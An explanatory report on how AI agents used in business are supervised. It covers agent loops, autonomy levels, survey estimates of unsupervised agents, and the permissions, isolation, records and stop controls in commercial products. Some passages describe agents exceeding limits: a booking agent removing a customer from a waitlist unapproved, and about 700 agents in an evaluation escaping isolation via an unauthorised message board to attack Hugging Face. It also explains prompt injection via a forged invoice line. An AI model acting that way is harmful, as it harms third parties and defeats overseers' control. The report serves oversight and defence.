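# AI agents at work and who supervises them

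## What AI agents are and what supervising them involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change something outside the conversation. The tools are ordinary software for tasks such as running a command on a computer, sending an email or ordering a bank transfer. Each use of a tool is an action, or "tool call" in technical writing. Companies now give agents work such as changing program code, answering customers and paying bills. Supervising an agent means watching what it does and being able to prevent, stop or correct its actions.

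Researchers and companies have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells agents that run on them, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, adds in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that agents usually do some planning of their own over multiple steps towards a goal set by a user. The difference matters little for supervision, because both definitions depend on the system's ability to take actions.

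### The agent loop

Most current agents depend on a large language model, the same kind of model that produces a chatbot's answers. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot perform actions such as making a payment on its own. The rest of the agent is software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Bolin (2026), who helps build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes its cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for an action. If it returns a request, the software performs the action, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of actions.

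A company might set an agent to read its suppliers' invoices and pay them. The agent opens the accounts mailbox and finds a bill from a cleaning firm. The software adds the bill's text to the prompt, and the model outputs a request for the matching purchase order, which the software fetches. The amounts agree, so the model requests the cleaning firm's bank details and then a payment. The bank's confirmation comes back as another result, and the agent moves on to the next invoice. When the mailbox is empty, it writes the accounts clerk a short message saying it has paid the week's bills.

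That closing message is the least important thing the agent has produced. Bolin makes the same point about Codex, whose main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. The invoice agent's main output is the payments it has made, and a clerk who reads only the message has not checked them.

Two features of the loop make an agent hard to supervise. First, each action depends on the results of earlier ones, so the company cannot list in advance everything the agent will do, and a figure the agent misreads at the start can carry through to the payment. Second, the results are text, some of it written by strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, hoping the model will follow them, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a fraudster might add a line to an invoice that tells the agent to use a new bank account for an existing supplier.

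A chatbot can make the same mistakes as an agent about whether an invoice is genuine, but no money moves until a clerk acts on its answer. The clerk is therefore a safeguard, meaning any measure that limits, checks, records or stops what the system does, even if nobody planned it as one. The Australian Signals Directorate, CISA (2026), the American cyber-defence agency, and agencies in three other countries make a similar distinction in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They say that generative AI makes content for people to use or act on, while agents can act without a person stepping in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, also notes that chatbots often do harm through the people who act on their output, whereas agents can do it directly.

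An AI agent can directly harm people who have no dealings with it, as a small case from Australia shows. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a customer had used to book gym classes. The agent reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

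One product can be both a chatbot and an agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites through the same chat window, so a user may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the chat.

### Supervision before, during and after an action

Supervision before an action takes two forms, permissions and approval. Permissions fix what the agent is able to do. IMDA distinguishes the systems an agent can reach from what it may do there, in particular whether it can only read data or can also change it. The company could let the invoice agent read the mailbox and the purchase orders, prevent it from editing supplier records, and restrict payments to bank accounts already on file. A payment to the new account in the fraudulent line would then be blocked even if the agent tried to make it. But permissions that allow a correct payment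 to the cleaning firm also allow a second payment of the same bill. Permissions also have to cover every tool. The sandbox in Codex, a confined area that limits which files and networks a command can touch, applies only to Codex's own command tool, and Bolin notes that tools connected from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Asking about every payment would be slow, so the company has to choose which ones need approval. It could let the agent decide, but an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. A fixed rule, such as IMDA's example of requiring approval for payments above a set amount, avoids that problem, but it doesn't catch a series of wrong payments that are each below that amount.

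Supervising an agent while it works means monitoring it and interrupting it when necessary. The clerk watches a live record of the agent's actions and stops it when the same supplier appears twice. Anthropic found that people who were new to its coding agent, Claude Code, tended to approve actions one at a time, while experienced users let it run and interrupted it more often. The company concluded that good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and its evidence comes overwhelmingly from software work. As it acknowledges, programmers can test and compare code before they release it. With a payment, the bank may have sent the money before the clerk notices the duplicate.

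Supervision after an agent has acted consists of reviewing the action and, where possible, reversing it. A reviewer compares the payments with the invoices and purchase orders, which requires a record of what the agent did and what information it had at the time. Some actions are easier to reverse than others. An employee can restore an altered database entry from a backup, and an honest supplier will return a double payment if asked, but a fraudster will not return the money. The harder an action is to undo, the earlier someone has to supervise it. Reviewing a fraudulent payment still has some value, since it may show which permission was missing and help protect the next invoice.

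### Five levels of autonomy

The agent's design determines how much of this supervision falls to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. It divides autonomy into five levels, each named for the role that remains to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. The table applies the five levels to the invoice agent.

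| Level | User's role | Division of work | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | The clerk processes the bills and has the agent look up purchase orders |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | The agent handles routine bills while the clerk handles disputed ones |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over | The agent plans the week's payments and asks the clerk which suppliers should come first |
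| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential action | The agent pays alone and asks before any payment above a limit |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the record and switch the agent off | The agent pays every bill it accepts, and the clerk can only watch or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A company can require a very capable agent to ask before each action, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow task. They suggest the lowest level for high-stakes work that needs expertise and level 4 for work with many small decisions. They doubt that level 5 is worth its risks in most cases, with exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse. Invoices don't fit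 neatly into any of these categories because most are routine but a few could be ruinous, so a level 4 agent with a payment limit looks like the natural choice.

An agent's autonomy level does not show how much damage it can do. An agent that can only mark invoices as suspicious could run at level 5 with little danger, while a level 3 agent with unrestricted access to the bank account could do serious harm between consultations. IMDA, which condenses the five levels into four, therefore treats the range of permitted actions separately from autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, which proposes scoring agents by inspecting their code, also rates impact alongside oversight.

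The level also doesn't describe what the user actually does. If a clerk assigned to approve payments clicks "allow" on every one, the agent makes the same payments it would at level 5. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4. They also observe that an agent that needs only one easy approval to produce a risky result poses similar risks to an agent that needs no approval.

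Sources disagree on whether fully autonomous agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, repeats the view that none is yet in operation, but Staufer and colleagues grade some browser agents and some agents inside companies at levels 4 to 5. Much of the disagreement seems to be about scope. An invoice agent that starts whenever an email arrives and pays without asking has full autonomy during that job, although people chose its tools and wrote its instructions beforehand.

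### Who can supervise, and what they can see

The clerk is one of several parties who might supervise the invoice agent, and each can see different things about it. The developer makes the underlying AI model. The platform sells the product in which the company built and runs the agent, and may be the same firm as the developer. The deployer is the company that puts the agent to work. Auditors and regulators are outside all of these firms.

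A developer can see the text that passes through its model, including each request for an action. Anthropic says that when customers build their own agents, it cannot reliably link separate requests into one continuous piece of work, so it studies actions in isolation. It also cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed the output. In Claude Code, where Anthropic is both developer and platform, it can follow whole sessions. Some customers also choose arrangements under which the developer stores none of their data, an option that Bolin describes at OpenAI, which leaves the developer less to examine afterwards. In the invoice case, the developer may see a request to pay the cleaning firm without learning that it was the second such request.

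The platform provider supplies the tools, the permission settings and the record of actions. It knows which controls exist but sees only part of how customers use them. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for their own workflows. Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but customers can change that setting, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. HubSpot cannot anticipate every situation in which customers will use the agents, and customers cannot inspect the behaviour of the underlying model.

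Only the deployer has the contracts and purchase orders that show whether a payment is right. It can also narrow the agent's permissions or withdraw the agent. But it cannot see why the model asked for a particular payment. In Bolin's example, OpenAI's servers return a short summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI can decipher. The individual user may have less information than the deployer. An approval prompt might show the clerk a payee and an amount without the email that led to them.

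Outside auditors and regulators depend on what the other parties disclose or what the law lets them demand. Staufer and colleagues found no public information about third-party testing for most of the products they surveyed. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies test agents and issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which each may run. A certificate would apply only to a specific set of tools and environment, so the company would need to renew it after connecting the invoice agent to a second bank. The certificate would not show whether the clerk reads the prompts.

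Staufer and colleagues warn that when each party sees only part of an agent's activity, responsibility may not clearly fall on any single party. The deployer is best placed to notice everyday errors, because only it can compare a payment with the amount owed. But a fault in the model itself might appear to each deployer as one odd payment, and only the developer or the platform, which can compare many customers' records, would have much chance of recognising a pattern.

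### How much supervision to keep

None of these parties can watch everything. IMDA calls for meaningful human control but concedes that continuous human oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale. The reason is largely economic. The company bought the invoice agent to save the clerk's time, and most of that saving disappears if the clerk opens every bill and purchase order before approving a payment. Opening none of them keeps the whole saving but lets the agent's mistakes through. How much a firm checks between these extremes depends partly on how much work checking takes, which Anthropic expects to be greater in fields such as finance than in software. Someone has to decide how much supervision to keep, whether that is the platform that chooses the default setting, the manager who counts the hours saved, or the clerk with a queue of approval prompts.

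## How many agents are in use, and how many without safeguards

Most estimates of how many AI agents companies run, and how many work without safeguards, come from businesses that sell agents or software for managing them. The largest totals come from Gravitee, a Denver company that sells agent management software. In February, Gravitee (2026) announced that large firms in the US and UK had deployed 3 million agents, of which 47% were "not actively monitored and not secured". By June its total had grown to 7,239,650. According to Gravitee's *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026), 2,445,553 of them, or 34%, acted without approval.

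### How a survey becomes a count of millions

Gravitee estimated the number of agents from a survey. In December 2025, the polling company Opinion Matters questioned 750 technology leaders on its behalf, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, at banks and other firms with at least 250 employees. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) reports that these firms had an average of 36.9 agents each. Gravitee multiplied that average by government estimates of the number of firms of that size, 77,000 in the US and 8,250 in the UK, to get a total of 3,145,725 agents.

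The June total was calculated the same way. Gravitee had released the UK part, 713,130 agents, about three weeks earlier, together with Gamma, a new agent management product. Mitchell (2026), in *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130*, noted that the numbers came from polling, not direct measurement. Dividing the UK figure by 8,250 firms gives exactly 86.44 agents per firm, and dividing the rest of the total by 77,000 gives exactly 84.76. The agents acting without approval make up 33.78% of the total. The seven-digit total was therefore calculated from a few averages and is no more precise than the answers of 750 people.

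Because this total is an average multiplied by 85,250 firms, raising the average by one agent adds 85,250 to the total. The average may also be far from what a typical firm has. If 19 firms run 20 agents each and one runs 1,320, the average is 85. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), released in November, reports that only 7% of organisations had more than 150 agents in April, so a few very large fleets may have raised the June average. Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, a survey of more than 1,500 businesses by a company that sells automation software, reports a much lower average of 28 agents per business among those that had deployed any. Across the same 85,250 firms, that would make about 2.4 million agents, a third of Gravitee's June total.

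The calculation also assumes that the 750 respondents represent every large firm, including those with no agents. Technology chiefs at firms without agents probably have less reason to answer a survey about them. A US Census Bureau survey allows a rough check, although it covers AI in general, not agents specifically. Every two weeks it asks 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the results published on 22 October 2026, in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in some business function. If only those firms had agents, and each had Gravitee's average number, the US part of the June total would fall from 6.5 million to 2.7 million.

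Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found a higher share in *Firm Data on AI*. They surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI, which would put the US figure at 4.5 million. Both percentages include firms that use only chatbots, so the share with agents must be smaller. But if Gravitee's sample included enough firms without agents, its average already accounts for them and needs no correction.

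The wording of these surveys strongly affects their results. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and about 10% of firms said yes. When it began asking about any business function, measured adoption rose to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The word "agent" is even more open to interpretation. *Defining AI Agents* describes one scale of autonomy that starts with systems that can do a single automated task, and another that reserves the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI. Two technology chiefs with identical software could therefore honestly report very different numbers of agents.

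Even companies that agree on what an agent is could count their agents differently. The company with the invoice agent from the previous section could count it as one agent, as one for each office that uses it, or as one for each copy that starts when a batch of bills arrives. Similarly, a coding agent that 500 programmers use could count as one agent or 500.

Many firms also do not know about all the agents in their systems. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, reported in April that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents. In another of its surveys, funded by the agent security company Zenity, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Such agents would make the survey totals too low, while an unrepresentative sample would probably make them too high. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

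Gravitee says the number of agents appears to be doubling every six months. The evidence for that rate is thin because part of the rise from 36.9 agents per firm to about 85 may reflect who answered and what they counted. But growth itself is credible. In Gravitee's later surveys, the share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% in April to 16% in October. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. McKinsey's figure is the share of firms expanding their use of agents, which managers can report more easily than the number of agents they have.

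### Unmonitored agents and unapproved actions

Gravitee's 47% in February is the share of agents that nobody monitors and secures, while its 34% in June is the share that can act without approval. The lower figure in June therefore doesn't show an improvement. An agent can have one safeguard without the other. An invoice agent might pay bills without approval while a clerk watches a live record, or it might ask before every payment but keep no record. If both percentages applied to the same 100 agents, between 0 and 34 of them could lack both safeguards, and between 47 and 81 could lack at least one.

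The 47% is also somewhat uncertain. CSO Online, reporting on the same survey, said that firms did not actively monitor and secure an average of 53% of their agents. Since the two numbers add up to 100, one of them is probably the monitored share, given by mistake. A later release, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), lists unmonitored shares from 42% in healthcare to 50% in manufacturing. Those figures fit the 47%, but if Gravitee swapped the two shares in the first release, it could have repeated the error in the later one.

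Both percentages are also hard to convert into a number of agents. CSO Online describes the 53% as a mean percentage, which suggests that each firm's answer counted equally, whatever the size of its fleet. If one firm monitors none of its 10 agents and another monitors all of its 190, the average of their unmonitored shares is 50%, but only 10 of the 200 agents, or 5%, are unmonitored. Gravitee got its figure of 1.5 million agents "at risk of going rogue" by applying the percentage to the whole estimated population. That works only if firms with large fleets monitor about the same proportion of their agents as firms with small ones.

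Gravitee's surveys of April and October 2026 offer a better comparison because they report the same measure. Firms monitored and secured 56% of their agents in April and 57% in October, so the share without that protection barely changed, from 44% to 43%. If fleets grew over those six months, as the other figures suggest, the number of agents without that protection grew too. The October survey, of 900 technology leaders in six sectors, also found that firms enforced a policy on what the agent could do for an average of 51% of their agents.

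### Surveys of organisations and of users

Other surveys measure organisations rather than their agents, and they tend to produce higher percentages. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* report of January 2026. Only 21% said their organisations had a mature governance model for agents, so about 80% lacked one. Deloitte's demanding definition of maturity includes clear rules about which decisions need human approval, real-time monitoring that flags unusual behaviour, and records of the full chain of an agent's actions. The result doesn't mean that 80% of agents lack safeguards, because a firm that restricts its invoice agent to known bank accounts and approves every large payment could still be among the 80% if its records are incomplete.

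Deloitte's later survey, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), gives a milder picture, perhaps because it asked about preparedness and not maturity. It covered 501 leaders at American organisations that were at least piloting agents. About 39% considered themselves prepared on risk, security and governance. Only 15% had scaled up groups of agents that work together across departments, and many of those were using them for low-risk work. Deloitte sells advice that an unprepared company might buy, but the 15% figure at least suggests that many firms with weak governance are still running agents on a limited scale.

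*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports one of the newest surveys, in which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The question covered five kinds of AI, including predictive analytics and chatbots, so the result doesn't show what share of agents work this way. The question also grouped agents that follow narrow rules unreviewed together with agents that complete whole processes alone. Pogorelec notes that the managers described what they believed their teams were running. Her article quotes the head of Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI projects, about the results.

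*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents either let agents make certain changes to live software based on automated checks alone or were building systems to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. Neither figure separates the firms that already allow such changes from those that only plan to. Plumb interprets the fall as growing hesitation, but a drop of 19 percentage points in a month could also come from a change in who answered.

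People who work with agents describe closer involvement. In a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that also sells software to companies, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents finish tasks without human intervention. This is compatible with Gravitee's 34%, because Stack Overflow's survey counts people, not agents. A programmer who corrects a coding agent all day counts the same as a colleague who leaves 20 agents running overnight. Technology chiefs may also be thinking of agents that start automatically and have no particular user.

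Percentages from large firms are also weak evidence about small ones. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey by Ipsos and the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, the charitable arm of a business lobby. Among small-business workers who used AI, 6% said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. Most used it for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising.

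The table sets out the main estimates, with the questions as the sources describe them. Its last row comes from records of use.

| Source and date | Sample | Question | Result | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, February 2026 | 750 technology leaders, US and UK, firms with 250 or more staff | How many agents has the firm deployed, and what share is not actively monitored and secured? | 3 million after extrapolation; 47%, or 53% in CSO Online | Sells agent management |
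| Gravitee, June 2026 | 750 technology leaders, US and UK | How many agents, and what share acts without approval? | 7,239,650 after extrapolation; 34% | Sells agent management; launched a new product that month |
| Gravitee, November 2026 | 900 technology leaders, US and UK | What share of agents is monitored and secured, and what share has an enforced policy? | 57%; 51% | Sells agent management |
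| Jitterbit, 2026 | More than 1,500 businesses | How many agents has the business deployed? | Average of 28 among businesses with agents | Sells automation software |
| Deloitte, January 2026 | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, all involved in their firms' AI programmes | Does the organisation have a mature governance model for agents? | 21% yes | Sells advice on AI |
| McKinsey, August 2026 | Firms with revenue above $1 billion | Is the firm scaling agents? | 40% yes, up from 27% | Sells advice on AI |
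| US Census Bureau, October 2026, charted by Willison | 200,000 businesses every two weeks | Has the business used AI in any function in the last two weeks? | 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff | Government statistics |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 998,481 actions by customers' agents | Does the action appear to have a safeguard or a person involved, and can someone undo it? | 80% some safeguard; 73% some human involvement; 0.8% irreversible | Sells the model that the agents use |

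### What one developer's records show

Anthropic studied agents' actions rather than managers' beliefs about them. It drew a random sample of 998,481 actions from its public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. It then had Claude use the agent's standing instructions, the preceding conversation and other context to judge each action. Claude assessed whether the agent appeared to have a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, whether a person was involved in any way, and whether the action was reversible. It found some safeguard for 80% of actions and some human involvement for 73%, and it classed 0.8% as irreversible.

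Claude found no visible safeguard in 20% of actions and no visible person in 27%. Anthropic checked some of these classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation can contain a message from a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a message the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats 73% as an upper limit on the share of actions with human involvement. But the records leave out some supervision, including later reviews and any safeguards outside the text Claude examined. The 27% is best understood as a minimum for actions with nobody visible in the record.

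Being involved in some way is also a weaker condition than supervision, since the person may have set the task and never looked at the individual actions. Claude found human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If customers give agents more complex work, the overall percentage will probably fall, even if people supervise each kind of task as they do now.

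Nearly half the actions in the sample were software engineering, while other fields such as finance and customer service each made up no more than a few percent. Because Anthropic sampled actions and not agents, an agent that edits files hundreds of times is far more likely to appear than one that makes a single payment. The records date from late 2025 and early 2026, before Gravitee's two later surveys, and cover only Anthropic's customers, who may work differently from those of other developers. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that people remain in control of agents that use its model, although it published the limitations with the results and warned that reassuring averages can hide risky uses.

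The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible, about 8,000 in this sample, isn't a measure of serious damage. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which may be harmless. Some actions in the sample may not have affected anyone, because Claude could not distinguish real work from tests. Multiplying the 0.8% by the 20% of actions without a safeguard can't reliably show how many irreversible actions lacked one, because customers may protect those actions more carefully than others. The share of all actions that were both irreversible and unguarded could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%.

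Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk and independence of agents' actions from 1 to 10. Automatic cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for independence and only 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for independence and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic advises using these scores to compare actions, not as exact measurements. Each score is an average for a group of similar actions, so a single very large trade among many small ones could barely change it.

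### Agents, actions and money

The share of agents' work that is unsupervised depends heavily on whether one counts agents, actions or money. Work is supervised, as the term is used here, if a person approves the agent's actions or watches them as they happen.

| Agents | Supervised? | Actions a day, all together | Money paid out a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 that sort email | No | 250 | $0 |
| 3 that write code | Yes | 1,600 | $0 |
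| 1 that pays small bills | No | 100 | $10,000 |
| 1 that pays large bills | Yes | 50 | $90,000 |

Six of the ten agents (60%) are unsupervised. They take 350 of the 2,000 daily actions (17.5%) and pay out $10,000 of the $100,000 (10%). In a survey of technology chiefs, the company would appear to leave most of its agents unsupervised, but a developer's records would show people involved in more than four-fifths of the actions.

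If the manager moves the clerk from the large bills to the small ones, the unsupervised share of agents stays at 60%. The unsupervised share of actions falls slightly, to 15%, because the small-bill agent is the busier of the two. But the unsupervised share of the money rises from 10% to 90%. Gravitee's method would show no change and Anthropic's would show a small improvement, even though the company had become more exposed.

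The amount of money agents pay out is only a rough guide to the damage they could do. The coding agents move no money, but one of them could delete a customer database. A fuller calculation would estimate the worst plausible loss from each kind of action and how much of it the company could recover. This would take more work than counting agents and require knowledge that probably only the deployer has.

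### The range the evidence supports

The published surveys are consistent with roughly one to seven million agents at large firms in the US and UK. The upper end is Gravitee's June estimate. The lower end, about 970,000, applies Jitterbit's average of 28 agents only to the 40.7% of large firms that report using AI, and assumes that British firms resemble American ones. The true number could be below this range if many of those firms have only chatbots, or above it if firms have kept adding agents since June or have many that their technology chiefs don't know about. The range excludes smaller firms, other countries and people who run agents for themselves.

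On most of these measures, between about a fifth and a half of actions or agents lack a safeguard, though each measures something different. In Anthropic's records, 20% of actions had no visible safeguard and at least 27% had no visible human involvement. Gravitee's respondents say that 34% of agents act without approval, 43% are not both monitored and secured, and about half have no enforced policy. The lower figures come from a sample dominated by software engineering, and the higher ones from a company that sells a product to fix these gaps. The surveys cannot show whether the same agents lack all these safeguards or different agents lack different ones.

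None of these sources estimates how much money unsupervised agents control or how much damage they could do. Surveys could begin to measure this by asking firms for the largest payment an agent can make without approval, which a finance department is more likely to know than the number of agents the firm has.

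## Permissions, records and stop controls in the products on sale

A cap on the size of an agent's payments works whether or not anyone is watching. A deployer can set up other safeguards in advance too: isolated environments, records of the agent's actions and controls that stop it. These take less of people's time than approving every action, because people are needed mainly at the start and when something goes wrong. Most widely used agent products document at least some of these safeguards but leave much of the work to the customer.

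### Permissions

A deployer restricts an agent's permissions by giving it its own account and deciding what that account can do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, lists the usual measures: credentials that open only certain systems, separate permissions for each tool, and spending caps. Besides limiting the invoice agent to suppliers on file, the company could give it a bank login capped at $10,000 a day. A forged invoice could still mislead the model, but the bank would not send more than $10,000 that day.

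Letting the agent use an employee's account is quicker. Agents on Zapier's platform work through the customer's accounts with other software companies, and each account's permissions limit what the agent can do there, according to the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry. If the clerk connects an account that can only read invoices, the agent can only read them, but if the finance director connects hers, the agent may also be able to edit supplier records, which its job doesn't require. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a survey for the security company Aembit in which just over half of respondents said that agents at least occasionally inherit access intended for people or other systems.

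Managers often believe their agents' permissions are narrower than they are. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum access for the job. At least 61% were therefore confident without taking that precaution. Cequence sells protection for agents, but a skewed sample alone can't explain the gap, because the same respondents gave both answers.

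Agents can also keep their permissions after people stop using them. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks and found that 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days. Some of these may do quarterly work, but 44% had not run for 180 days. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start in response to an unverified web request from outside the company.

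Credentials that expire reduce this risk, but 40% of developers surveyed by 1Password, which sells password management software, said they gave agents persistent access. Expiring credentials can also interrupt work. One network administrator blamed a major outage on an agent using an expired credential, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026). The administrator's company took a long time to find the cause because it kept almost no records for non-human accounts.

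Narrow permissions are less effective when agents work together. Arrakis found that some agents could pass a task to another agent, which carried it out under its own credentials and returned the result. An invoice agent with no access to personnel files could get an employee's bank details by asking a payroll agent for them. To prevent this, the deployer must restrict which agents can call each other and what they can request. In Gravitee's October 2026 survey, 97% of respondents said they ran agents that call other agents.

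Permissions limit what an agent can do, but not the purpose for which it does it. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a purchasing agent that a company intends only to suggest suppliers, but which emails one of them to ask for a quote. Removing its permission to send email would prevent this, but would also block the emails the company wants it to send. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes the same trade-off, in which stricter rules reduce the risk of disaster but may block harmless actions.

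### Isolated environments

Permissions determine what a system lets an agent do, while isolation determines which systems and files the agent can reach. The agent might run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, or in a sandbox like the one in Codex. Someone has to choose which folders and network addresses to leave open. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI makes this choice for ChatGPT Agent, which runs on a computer OpenAI hosts, with limited network access. Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders, and the user can switch on a sandbox that also restricts its commands' network access.

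Isolation suits programming better than payments. A coding agent can work on a copy of the code, so a mistaken command damages only the copy. The invoice agent cannot work without access to the mailbox and the bank, and an attacker can exploit both connections. A company can test the agent with a simulated bank first, but it eventually has to connect the real one.

An isolated environment may also have openings that its designers missed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated an OpenAI security evaluation in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

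### Records

A useful record shows which agent acted, on whose instructions, with which tools and with what result. The platform may log each run, but the deployer has to keep those logs long enough and match them with records from the bank and other systems. With good records, a company that discovers one wrong payment can find every other payment with the same fault. Some laws also require companies to keep records.

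Shared accounts make records much less useful. If the invoice agent logs in as the clerk, the bank records the agent's payments as the clerk's. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (2026) reports a survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, in which 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. Only 17% of the organisations in Gravitee's October survey gave each agent its own identity.

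In the Palo Alto survey, 40% of organisations, and 46% of those in finance, said they had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions. This gets harder with time, and only one in eight of Gravitee's respondents could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. An invoice agent needs records that last longer than 30 days, since a supplier may wait a month or more before asking about a missing payment.

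### Stop controls

The simplest stop control is a button that ends one run. The deployer has to decide who may press it and how that person will learn that something is wrong. Stopping the agent prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones, and it can leave work half finished. If the invoice agent stops after sending a payment but before marking the bill as paid, the next run may pay the bill again. An agent that starts whenever an email arrives will start again with the next email unless someone switches off the trigger or withdraws the agent's credentials.

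Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms, the customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company that suspects its invoice agent of paying twice would also have to stop the agents that answer customers, so a manager might wait for proof while the payments continue. Shared credentials cause a similar problem, because cancelling one can disrupt every service that depends on it. This may be one reason only 6% of Gravitee's respondents could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, although 58% had already had to revoke an agent's access during an incident.

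A company can also have software stop an agent automatically. Microsoft added this option in 2025 to Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio adds near real time security controls for AI agents* (2025) explains that before an agent acts, Copilot Studio sends the agent's plan to a monitoring system the customer has connected. Microsoft says that if this system detects a threat, it stops the agent at once and notifies the user. The customer can connect Microsoft's own security product, another company's or one it has built. The protection depends on how well the connected system detects threats, and a customer that connects nothing doesn't get it.

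### What 30 products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* compares the public documentation of these safeguards for 30 widely used general-purpose products. Staufer and colleagues collected 45 fields of information on each product, using material public by 31 December 2025 and correspondence with the companies. Eight of the fields concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Public information was missing for 66% of the safety entries for business platforms, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

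Only two of the eight fields cover safeguards directly, the ones on guardrails (the Index's term for technical protections against harmful actions) and on isolation. They account for at most 30 of the 135 gaps, so the total is not a count of missing safeguards. The other fields cover matters such as safety tests, known incidents and rewards for reporting security flaws. The Index lists records and stop controls outside these eight, among its fields on autonomy and control.

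| What the Index found | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Documented isolation | 9 |
| Detailed record of actions, with the model's reasoning visible | 10 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |

The four products in the last row are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n, a tool for automating office work.

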